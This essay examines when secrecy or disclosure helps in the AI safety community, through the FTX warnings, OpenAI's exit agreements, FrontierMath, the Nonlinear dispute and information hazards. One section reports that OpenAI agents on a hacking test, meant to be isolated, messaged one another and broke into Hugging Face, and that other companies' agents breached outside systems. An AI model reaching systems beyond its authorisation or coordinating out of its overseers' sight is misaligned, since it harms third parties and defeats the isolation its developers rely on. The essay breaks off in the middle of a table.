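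Altman later gave much of the credit to a different writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, and that he had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If this is right, it should worry people who publish warnings. But Altman wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, and he may have been partly teasing a critic. He can also report what he read more reliably than what he would have done if he had not read it.

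*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how a race between the United States and China could end with people losing control of AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat he had read it. Very few reports by small nonprofits reach such a powerful reader. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In July the administration published an AI plan that aimed mainly to speed up development. Although Vance read the scenario, there is no documented evidence that it influenced policy. He may have argued for caution in private, or he may have taken the race with China more seriously than the warning about it.

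The link between a text and a response is clearest for an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in September 2026. "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Because Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, Amodei almost certainly affected at least the timing and form of that promise.

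However, OpenAI had its own reasons to move in that direction. In August it had announced a pause in some of its training after its agents attacked another company's systems. Its reply to Amodei was also a promise, and promising is easier than changing how a company works. Amodei also ran one of OpenAI's main competitors and had made a commitment on its behalf, which put pressure on OpenAI that the same essay by an unknown researcher could not have.

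All three cases are famous because somebody powerful responded, so they can't show how often that happens. They do show that one reader can bring an idea to a much larger audience. Bostrom was an academic philosopher whose readers included Musk, and Musk had millions of followers. Someone with a small audience therefore can't assume it will stay small, although very few papers by little-known researchers ever reach a reader like Musk.

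### Why "nobody cared" is weak evidence

A person's usual experience of sharing information can be a poor guide to the average effect when a few responses have very large effects. Suppose nobody responds to 999 out of 1,000 disclosures, and the remaining one does 10,000 units of harm. The typical disclosure is harmless, but the average harm is ten units. If keeping each disclosure secret would have done two units of harm through lost help and duplicated work, sharing was the right choice in 999 cases, but sharing all 1,000 was a mistake because it did five times as much harm as secrecy would have.

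Someone who made 100 of these disclosures would have about a 90 per cent chance of never making the harmful one, and would then truthfully report that nobody cared. Even if one disclosure in 50 had serious consequences, about 13 people in 100 would still get through 100 disclosures without any. So when people become more open and notice no response, their experience is good evidence that strong reactions are uncommon, but almost no evidence about whether they are too rare to matter.

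The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a few papers get most of the citations, a few papers probably also do most of the good, and a group that publishes nothing gives up its chance of contributing one. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper whose reception pleased MIRI so much, may have been worth more to the field than dozens of others combined. Rare large effects are therefore a reason for secrecy only when the harmful ones are more likely or larger than the helpful ones, which depends on the information being shared.

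It also helps that the large effects are partly predictable. A disclosure is more likely to change what a listener does if they were already looking for the information, can use it easily and have reason to trust it. In another LessWrong discussion, a user asked whether to censor ideas about how AI could go wrong. Someone replied that it probably doesn't matter unless you have done a lot of research to establish that your idea is new and powerful. Someone who has done that research has already tested the first two of the five steps, and can no longer assume that the idea is probably wrong or already known.

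## What happens when warnings and incidents are kept private?

Silence can also do harm, especially when people keep quiet about a warning. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in an online argument about a confidentiality request that, as far as he could tell, confidentiality and other limits on the flow of information had caused most of the major failures around him in recent years.

He did not list the failures in that comment, and his claim is harder to test than it looks. Suppose people in a small field make 100 important decisions, and 80 of them involve something confidential. If one decision in ten goes badly, whether or not it involves a secret, eight of the ten failures will involve confidentiality even though it caused none of them. To show that an information boundary caused a failure, one has to find someone who knew something useful and, without the boundary, would have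 told people willing to listen and act.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Disasters that secrecy contributed to tend to become public, but people rarely hear about harm that discretion prevented, such as when nobody repeated a false accusation. Some harmful secrets also stay hidden, so it is hard to say whether the known cases overstate or understate how harmful secrecy is.

### Early warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

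Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. They planned to give half its profits to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason to do the most good. Its donors support much AI safety research. In 2019 Bankman-Fried started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and more than $8 billion of customers' money disappeared. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

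Some of his colleagues had turned against him more than four years earlier. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, describes a meeting in April 2018 at which Alameda's other managers offered to buy him out if he resigned. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

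Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to leaders of the movement. In 2018 and 2019, at least three people warned William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Others who heard the concerns included Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. According to TIME's sources, the leaders played the warnings down or treated them as an ordinary quarrel at a start-up.

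The warnings had therefore reached some of the people best placed to act on them, which counts against Habryka's claim. Confidentiality seems to have mattered more for people further from the centre. One AI safety researcher had several friends who left Alameda on bad terms. He didn't ask them for details, partly because he believed one of them had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer. By late 2020 he had heard enough to encourage this friend to speak publicly and to offer his support. The friend declined, having already told various people without effect.

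An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence also discouraged anyone who hoped to work for an effective altruist organisation from speaking against him. Praising him was much less risky. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, and vouched for him when Musk asked. When people share good opinions freely and bad ones only in confidence, outsiders form too favourable a view, even if everyone is honest.

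Nobody could have exposed the fraud in 2018, because prosecutors say it began in 2019. The former employees say they never foresaw anything on that scale. Even after the fraud began, only Bankman-Fried and three colleagues knew about it, according to trial testimony that Halperin (2023) cited when confirming the results of an investigation by the law firm Mintz.

The former employees could, however, have told the public about careless accounting and a chief executive they considered dishonest. Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns* describes 2018 documents in which Bankman-Fried himself admitted that nobody had been making sure the firm's trading and accounting were in order, though he wrote that Alameda had addressed these problems in March of that year. An investor could find reasons for concern without this information.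 Beltran (2022), in *In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried tweeted about a VC ‘horror story,’*, interviewed Alexander Pack, who met Bankman-Fried in November 2018, saw warning signs and walked away.

A public account might have prompted more investors to look as carefully as Pack did, and given customers a reason to keep their money elsewhere. But people might also have stopped taking it seriously by the time it mattered most. MacAskill later explained that the people who left had expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX made enormous profits and attracted well-known investors, he thought the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. The main investor involved in the dispute had also kept some money in the firm. Several of the critics changed their minds too, and some traded on FTX or held much of their savings there.

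Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* raises the possibility that leaders of a charity lacked the expertise to weigh warnings about him, and that investigating them was a job for journalists and regulators. This may partly excuse the leaders, but it strengthens the case for disclosure, since journalists and regulators can't investigate a warning that circulates only among friends.

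Sharing warnings more widely might not have been enough. In November 2021 one person in the movement estimated a 10 per cent chance per year that FTX customers would lose money, mainly through hacks or bad investments, and lowered this to 5 per cent the following March. The forecaster had tried to discuss their concerns with others, but people were busy or worried about sharing sensitive information. They told one person everything, and later found that this person had forgotten most of it. In the forecaster's view, several people had each known part of the story but had not combined what they knew. Confidentiality made that harder, but disbelief and inattention probably mattered more.

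The investigation afterwards was also mostly private. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, commissioned the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced this finding but withheld further details because publishing them could reveal what people had said in confidence and weaken its legal protections. These were legitimate reasons to withhold the interviews, but the secrecy also made it hard for other organisations to learn what to do differently. Critics complained that the announcement didn't explain how leaders had handled the warnings, which was what they most wanted to know.

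### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality played a more direct part at OpenAI. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. Signing made them personally liable, without limit, for later damage to its finances or reputation. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was often worth millions of dollars.

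Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, so someone who had signed couldn't warn a friend who was thinking of joining OpenAI. Outsiders could easily take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

OpenAI also gave people little time to get advice, and Gizmodo reports that some had only a week to decide. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he might be unable to sell it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, also refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

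Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions, signed by Altman and other executives. This cast doubt on his statement, although executives don't always read everything they sign. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said the company had noticed the problem about a month before the story appeared.

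OpenAI dropped the policy within a week of its becoming public. On 22 May executives answered employees' questions at a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the next day the company promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the clauses unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

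Among these cases, this is the best evidence for Habryka's claim. Many people had known about the agreements, but a contract stopped them from speaking. OpenAI had threatened people's equity for about five years, and disclosure changed its behaviour in six days. It responded so fast partly because the audience included current employees, who had a lot of money at stake and whom it needed to keep.

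It is less clear whether the agreements had concealed anything dangerous about OpenAI's technology. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for more freedom to raise concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories may have had little more to reveal, or other agreements may still have bound them, such as the confidentiality obligations Kokotajlo had accepted when he joined OpenAI.

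Some former employees have since criticised OpenAI in much stronger terms. In April 2025 a group of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew about the company's practices. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his accusation is not proof. But the old agreements forbade this kind of statement, and a court can examine such accusations only if former employees are free to make them.

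OpenAI was not the only company with secret agreements of this kind. In *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, Habryka wrote that he was confident Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive never to criticise it or disclose the promise. He based this on private information he couldn't share with readers. They had reason to trust him, though, and his partial disclosure was enough to prompt a fuller one from an Anthropic co-founder. The co-founder replied that some of the company's severance agreements had contained such clauses, but that it had never tied them to vested equity. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

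### Who paid for FrontierMath?

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the problems, which were unpublished so that no system could have learned the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the work only after this announcement.

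In January 2025, a forum user complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems for independent tests.

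If Epoch had disclosed the funding from the start, mathematicians who disapproved of OpenAI could have declined to contribute, and readers would have known to treat the December score with some caution. This doesn't mean OpenAI cheated. Epoch later measured about 10 per cent for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, but OpenAI had tested a different version and probably used more computing power, so the scores are not directly comparable.

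The confidentiality clause caused this failure, since Epoch knew who was paying and had promised not to say. The damage was modest, mostly a loss of trust in the benchmark. Epoch might have avoided this with a weaker clause that let the two organisations keep their technical plans private but allowed Epoch to name its funder to anyone it asked for help.

### AI agents that reached other people's systems

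In 2026 AI companies had to decide how quickly to disclose a new kind of accident. Their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, had reached external computer systems without authorisation. When such an accident becomes public, other companies can check whether their own agents could do the same.

In the largest known case, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

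The initial disclosure took three days and the full reports took about six weeks. Hugging Face's customers needed to know quickly that someone had broken in, even if nobody yet knew who. Other AI companies could learn more from the finding in the full reports that agents meant to be separate had communicated, because those companies might be relying on the same kind of separation.

Other incidents took longer to become public. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. An incident in a Google test in May was not publicly confirmed until September.

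These gaps between an incident and its announcement don't measure secrecy by themselves, because they include any time before the company noticed the problem. A three-month gap could mean that poor monitoring delayed the discovery of a breach, which the company then announced the next day, or that the company discovered the breach at once and chose to wait. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the dates of the event and the announcement alone, so a useful incident report should also give the date of discovery.

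If an AI company had known in the spring about agents escaping from a faulty test and told its competitors, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July, though nobody can say whether it would have found the relevant fault. Companies that run similar tests have an obvious reason to act on such a warning.

It also mattered that Hugging Face noticed the attack and had its own reasons to announce it. When a victim doesn't notice an attack, the developer may be the only party that knows, and whether anyone else finds out depends on the developer's policy or the law.

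### Reasons to wait and duties to report

A company may have good reasons not to announce an incident right away. Its first explanation could be wrong, and a false public account is hard to correct. A detailed description could help someone repeat the attack before the victim fixes the weakness. Lawyers may warn that an admission will be used in a lawsuit, as Effective Ventures feared when it withheld details of its investigation. If the account blames a particular person, the company should in fairness hear that person's side first.

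Most of these reasons justify delaying the details but not hiding the incident. A company can tell the victim immediately, publish a brief notice once the danger has passed, and explain what happened after the investigation is finished. Setting a date also helps. MacAskill held back his account of the Alameda warnings because he thought he could speak in a few weeks, but the wait kept getting longer. He later apologised for leaving people with unanswered questions for so long.

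Companies can also warn one another privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their systems. A company may describe a fault more frankly to a few competitors bound by an agreement than to the public. But independent safety researchers, and organisations whose systems the agents might reach, don't hear about the fault.

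Aviation gets some of the benefits of both confidentiality and open sharing. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers in the United States. It removes identifying details from the reports and makes them available for others to study. People who promptly report unintentional mistakes also get some protection from penalties. This makes blanket opposition to confidentiality hard to defend, because promising to hide who made a mistake helps far more people learn about the mistake.

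Voluntary reporting systems work less well when the person expected to report also has the most to lose. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

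The California law might not cover a case like the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their own developers, so an agent could break into another company without clearly meeting it. California also exempts developers' incident reports to the government from its public records law. Even if a developer complies fully, a competitor running the same faulty test may learn nothing until the developer, the victim or a journalist makes the incident public.

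## Which information about people should stay private?

Even people who want companies to disclose accidents and researchers to share their plans usually agree that nobody should post a colleague's medical history online. Personal information can do harm even if only one reader acts on it, and a large audience is likely to include such a reader.

Suppose 2,000 people see the address of someone who has made enemies online, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to turn up at the door. The chance that at least one of them is willing is then about 86 per cent. Hardly anyone already knows where a particular researcher lives or what illnesses she has had, so disclosing this information changes a great deal.

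The researcher usually had no say in the disclosure and can't undo it. She can replace a leaked password in a minute, but changing a leaked home address requires an expensive move, and she can't change her medical history.

The procedure for information hazards in Nonlinear's summary would miss all of this, because its first step approves sharing anything unrelated to advanced technology or catastrophic risk, including people's home addresses. Nonlinear was thinking about dangers to the whole world, so personal information needs a different test.

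### Privacy as appropriate flow

People often want others to know private things about them, so secrecy would be a poor test of what should stay private. *Position* (2025), a paper about privacy and language models, gives the example of a patient who shares sensitive health information with the emergency services. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed a theory called contextual integrity that accounts for such cases. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she used it to argue that surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public.

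In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as medicine, friendship or work. These norms specify who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". She calls these terms the "transmission principle".

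Changing any of the five can turn a harmless flow of information into a violation. On a street, you can see the people who can see you. If someone puts up a camera, you can no longer see who is watching, so the terms have changed even though you were always in public. A friend who repeats the details of your troubled marriage has changed the recipient. But voters expect to learn how their representatives vote, and telling them violates no one's privacy.

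The theory helps to separate four kinds of information that people in a small field often hold about one another.

| Information | Why someone has it | Who else may appropriately learn it | Who should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health record | A doctor needs it to treat the patient | A specialist treating the same patient | The patient's employer |
| Home address | Colleagues need it to visit | An ambulance crew | A hostile crowd online |
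| A source's identity | An investigator promised to protect it | A lawyer the source has approved | The public |
| Complaint about conduct | A former employee wants to warn others | Someone considering a job with the same employer | People who only want gossip |

A complaint is the hardest of these because it is about two people. The person complaining may want to control who hears about it. The person accused never agreed to the disclosure. They have only a weak claim to hide serious misconduct from people it might harm, but they have a strong claim to respond, because the accusation may be false.

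The theory doesn't always give a clear answer. If a setting is too new to have its own norms, Nissenbaum looks for a similar older one, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. A flow that breaks the older setting's norms is suspect, but may still be acceptable if it serves important moral values or the purposes of the setting. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis objects that both steps leave a great deal open to argument. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis predicts that courts using the theory would tend to favour large companies over individuals, because companies can afford to argue better and more often.

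AI safety has a small version of this problem, because the same people are often friends, housemates, colleagues and advisers on one another's funding. Raemon, a member of Lightcone's team, observed that a casual comment about a friend may affect whether the friend gets a grant. If the comment is like gossip, the listener should be discreet about it, but if it is like a job reference, the speaker should be frank and perhaps, in fairness, mention the friend's strengths. Contextual integrity provides no way to decide which comparison is right, and people with more standing may find it easier to get their preferred one accepted.

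### Warning people about a named organisation

In 2023 Ben Pace, who also worked at Lightcone, investigated how Nonlinear had treated two former employees. He had been managing a shared office for people in AI safety and effective altruism when members of Nonlinear's core team visited. Someone told him that the two employees had terrible experiences at Nonlinear and were afraid to speak out.

Pace wanted to post a one-paragraph warning for the other people in the office that same week. According to *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, his source objected because a warning might provoke reprisals against the two former employees. When Pace later spoke to them, they feared that a weak accusation would be worse than none, because readers would shrug it off and Nonlinear would then quietly damage their careers. At almost every stage, Pace wanted to publish what he knew but found what he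 considered a legitimate reason not to. He spent about 320 hours on the investigation over six months.

In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) reported on interviews with 10 to 15 people, and he had offered most of them strict confidentiality. He gave two former employees the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, left some things out to protect people's privacy, and asked readers not to name or contact the two. He published only after both had agreed in writing.

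Some sources cared more about who would hear their information than about whether it spread. Four people would talk to Pace only if he passed nothing on to the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles complaints about people in the movement. Some thought sharing information with the team would hurt their chances of getting funding. *Notes on an investigation* includes an account from a team that receives complaints and discusses confidentiality and possible actions with people in calls. Some of these people want very little done, but share what they know so that the team can look for patterns.

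The pseudonyms protected Alice and Chloe from strangers and future employers, but can't have hidden them from Nonlinear. By Pace's count, the organisation had employed only two people in person, and one of its founders began talking about both as soon as Pace raised the subject.

Confidentiality also made it harder to treat the founders fairly. Early in the investigation, Pace wrote to a contact that he was confused about what he could ask the founders without breaking confidences. He told readers to allow for the fact that he had gone looking for negative information. Shortly before publishing, he sent the founders a long list of concerns, spoke to them for about three hours, and added a summary of their answers to the post. He paid each of the former employees $5,000 of his own money for their time and courage. Critics pointed out that investigative journalists generally avoid paying sources.

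Nonlinear replied that December with *Nonlinear's evidence debunking false and misleading claims*, which argues that most of the accusations were false, misleading or exaggerated. Nonlinear had told Pace that it had contracts, recordings and messages to prove this, and had asked for a week to assemble them, but he refused to wait. It threatened to sue over the refusal, but later decided not to. It believed he had refused because his sources feared retaliation. It also complained that people call it brave when someone of low status tells their side of a story, but call it retaliation when someone of high status does. Pace considered the founders' attempts to discourage criticism worse than anything else they had done.

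The refusal to wait is hard to defend. Another week would have added about 4 per cent to a six-month investigation. An accused organisation can use extra time to put pressure on sources, but Nonlinear already knew who the sources were and roughly what they had said. The founders could have corrected some errors in minutes. Pace wrote, for example, that only one person had gone through Nonlinear's incubation programme, and Nonlinear says there were six others. This mistake is minor, but it shows that the people an article accuses often know things its author doesn't. Pace later promised to compare the two accounts and acknowledge anything he had got wrong.

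One reader asked why Pace could name the founders when nobody was supposed to name his sources. A warning can't help someone considering a job unless it says which employer to avoid. It can still help without naming the source, although readers then have to rely on the investigator's judgement. Pace didn't think former employees who criticise an organisation normally have a right to anonymity, but he made an exception here because he thought the founders had given his sources good reason to fear retaliation.

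Nonlinear included personal information about the former employees in its reply, saying readers needed it to judge their credibility. It didn't name them, and Pace was grateful for that. Publishing a contract in answer to a complaint about pay is reasonable, because the contract bears directly on the accusation. The case for publishing facts that someone learned by living or working with a person is much weaker. People don't expect what they share with colleagues to become evidence in a public argument, and readers may use it to dismiss a complaint that is true.

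### What does a promise of confidentiality involve?

Alice and Chloe could negotiate with Pace for months, but most people agree to keep a secret within a few seconds. Raemon thinks they should spend a little longer on it. He first asks whether the matter is important at all, because many people who ask for secrecy only want the listener not to gossip. If the information gets out and does more damage than the speaker expected, the speaker remembers a solemn promise that the listener remembers only as politeness.

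Raemon therefore separates promises from reasonable efforts. *Parameters of Privacy* recommends making no promises by default, so that a promise still means something when somebody needs one. He usually offers to try, though not very hard, to keep the secret's reproduction number below one. He borrowed the term from epidemiology, where it means the average number of people each infected person infects. A secret with a number below one eventually stops spreading, but it may travel quite far first. It will reach two people on average if every two who know it tell one more between them, and ten if every ten tell nine more. He says that anyone who wants better protection is asking him for a favour.

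People may also want secrecy for different reasons. *Parameters of Privacy* distinguishes ownership from caution. A woman who tells a friend her feelings about a colleague may regard them as hers, to be used only in ways she would approve of. A physicist who explains how a reactor works doesn't own the physics but wants listeners to be careful with it. Caution can also mean giving the full context. If Carla overhears Bob insulting Alice in an improvised comedy scene, she does no harm by repeating the insult if she mentions that they were acting.

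Keeping a secret takes skill as well as good intentions. The person keeping it has to notice when a conversation is approaching the subject and change direction without making it obvious. Each secret may be easy to keep on its own, but someone with 10 or 100 small ones has to check every sentence against all of them. A time limit helps. In the discussion after a talk by Raemon, Pace said he was much more willing to keep a secret for three months than for four years.

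Raemon attaches one condition to all his promises of confidentiality. If he believes that someone is manipulating and harming people, he may reveal some of what that person told him. He added the condition after meeting a couple of people who had used his discretion to keep others from noticing what they were doing. It makes his promises less secure, because people who confide in him have to trust his judgement about what counts as harm. But he tells them about the condition beforehand, so they can decide to say nothing.

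The "onion test" for honesty is meant to stop people who keep secrets from misleading others about what kind of secrets they have. It treats a person or organisation as a series of layers, which others see as they get to know it better. Each layer can hide what is inside but must not mislead anyone about it. Someone who says she keeps her health private passes the test if a close friend later learns that she has diabetes. Someone who asks permission to take notes on a conversation, then uses them to mock the other person in a group chat, fails. He could have passed by saying that he also wanted to share his frank opinions with colleagues.

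Epoch AI could have passed the test by telling the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath that the project had a funder it couldn't name, if its contract had allowed even that. But the test depends on what people expect, and expectations differ. Saying that a secret exists can also reveal most of it, for instance when only one company could plausibly be the funder.

### Asking for secrecy afterwards

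A dispute in 2025 began because two people hadn't discussed any of this. Mikhail Samin was talking to Oliver Habryka about a project they were both helping with, along with a third party. Samin mentioned some of the third party's plans because he hoped Habryka would coordinate with it. Soon afterwards, Samin messaged Habryka asking him not to act on the information for any other purpose.

In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin (2025) wrote that Habryka replied after a week, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works." Habryka said he wouldn't make the information public, but would take it into account in his own plans. He disliked the third party and didn't want it to gain power. Samin had assumed someone so central to the field would agree at once. He accepted that people should expose wrongdoing, but said this information concerned only plans that others could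 disrupt if they learned about them early. In his view, a trustworthy person doesn't use information in a way that makes people regret sharing it.

Habryka, who had come to blame confidentiality for many failures around him, said the post misrepresented him. He argued that Samin had asked for much more than secrecy, because Samin wanted a promise not to use the information against the third party's interests. Habryka could keep quiet about a fact, but he didn't see how to stop it from influencing his decisions. He wondered whether the promise would let him write the fact in his private notes or mention it in a planning memo. Samin replied that he had never asked Habryka to forget anything, only not to try to use it for harm.

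Habryka also said that when someone asks for secrecy after telling him something, his general policy is to agree if he would have agreed beforehand. If not, the person can offer him something in return, or he may make a weaker promise, such as telling only his team. He said he had treated Samin's information as sensitive. Samin answered that Habryka had never explained this policy during their argument. A colleague of Habryka's confirmed that he keeps many secrets, including some that nobody explicitly asked him to keep.

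Several readers thought Samin had made a mistake by assuming that Habryka and the third party were allies. One compared his request to asking, "Can I tell you something, and you won't get mad?", to which the listener may say no. Another reader agreed that Samin had slipped up, but said the exchange had made them slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka. People sometimes blurt things out, and if they can't easily repair the mistake, they will say less in the first place, and Habryka won't know what he missed. Habryka replied that he wanted people to understand how burdensome it is to accept information with conditions attached, and to expect refusals.

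Habryka has the better argument about obligation, since nobody can bind a listener to terms the listener never accepted. His critics have a good point about how a flat refusal affects later conversations. Habryka and Samin also came close to a solution after the fact. Habryka said he might have kept the information private if Samin had acknowledged the imposition and owed him a very small favour. He doubted this would have worked with Samin, but Samin said it would have. The third party, which had the most to lose, took no part in the conversation.

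### What happens when people know you refuse secrets?

Samin thought that anyone with unusual confidentiality rules should tell people those rules before they share anything. *The true cost of fences* points out a danger in this, using the example of Aaron, an AI safety researcher who refuses to hear information hazards because he finds keeping them secret exhausting. Beth has an idea that she considers dangerous, and Aaron is the best person to assess it. Because she knows his rule, she has a reason to persuade herself that the idea isn't so dangerous, or to tell him only the parts that seem fairly safe. His rule therefore encourages people to be careless about what they tell him, even though he would have guarded the secret well.

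Something similar could happen with complaints. If a manager says she won't hear anything in confidence, an employee frightened by a colleague may say only that the colleague is "difficult" instead of describing what happened. That is too vague for the manager to check or the colleague to answer.

The essay advises people like Aaron to reconsider such rules. If they keep a rule that creates harmful incentives, it suggests that they hide it by giving no reason for refusing to listen, or even a false one. A reader objected that the argument was far too general, because ignoring or removing limits on conversation also has risks. Giving a false reason would also fail the onion test, and hiding the rule would invite the kind of accident Samin had. Aaron could avoid both problems by telling people about his rule and naming a colleague who is willing to hear secrets.

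## Which dangerous technical knowledge should stay closed?

Advocates of sharing argue that hardly anyone acts on what others disclose, but they make exceptions for a colleague's address and instructions for a weapon. Publishing the address endangers one household, while publishing the instructions could endanger people all over the world. Simple arithmetic shows why the exception for weapons is necessary.

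Suppose 50,000 people read a paper that explains how to make a biological weapon, one reader in a million would try it, and one attempt in ten would succeed. The chance that the paper leads to an attack is about 0.5 per cent, but if an attack would kill a million people, publishing the paper would cause 5,000 deaths on average. An essay on AI strategy could have as many readers, and as few who act on it, but do far less damage.

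These numbers are invented, but serious attempts do seem to be very rare. Companies that make custom DNA check orders for genes from dangerous organisms. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* quotes James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, who says the company has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He thinks the number of people really trying to misuse the technology may be close to zero.

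The same calculation can lead to too much secrecy. Any microbiology textbook has a tiny chance of helping a murderer, and multiplying that chance by a million deaths would justify closing most of biology. A group therefore needs to know what makes one disclosure more dangerous than another.

### What makes a disclosure dangerous?

The severity of a danger matters mainly for deciding how much thought a disclosure deserves. It doesn't settle whether to publish, because people also have more to gain from a warning when the danger is greater. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), as part of a framework for judging whether publishing research will help people misuse it more than it helps others protect themselves.

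Specific instructions are usually more dangerous than a general idea. One team found that an AI system for designing medicines could propose 40,000 molecules resembling nerve agents in under six hours. The researchers published this as a warning but withheld the chemical structures. Readers learned that the method worked but still needed considerable skill to use it.

Sometimes, though, most of the danger lies in the idea itself, because it is hard to think of and easy to carry out. Nonlinear's summary gives the example of poisoning Tylenol capsules. This had been possible for years, but people started doing it only after it was publicized.

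The risk of publishing also depends on how many people already have the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. A government weapons laboratory may not need the paper, and an untrained person can't follow it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers release. A paper alone helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained AI model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. A disclosure can therefore still be harmful even if a hostile state could have worked it out, because most criminals and terrorists are much less capable than a state.

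Researchers often say that if they don't publish a finding, somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Advocates of sharing instead judge a disclosure by its counterfactual effect, or what it changes compared with staying silent. If a researcher can't influence her rivals, this is the right measure of what her own silence achieves. But rival groups watch one another, and if each publishes because it expects the others to, they can all end up releasing something they would have preferred to keep back.

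### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Researchers who find flaws in software usually tell the maker privately, wait for a repair, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this often makes people safer. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since software has a constant supply of them.

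Their other examples have much weaker defences.

| What the research reveals | Can defenders fix the problem? | What does the fix require? |
|---|---|---|
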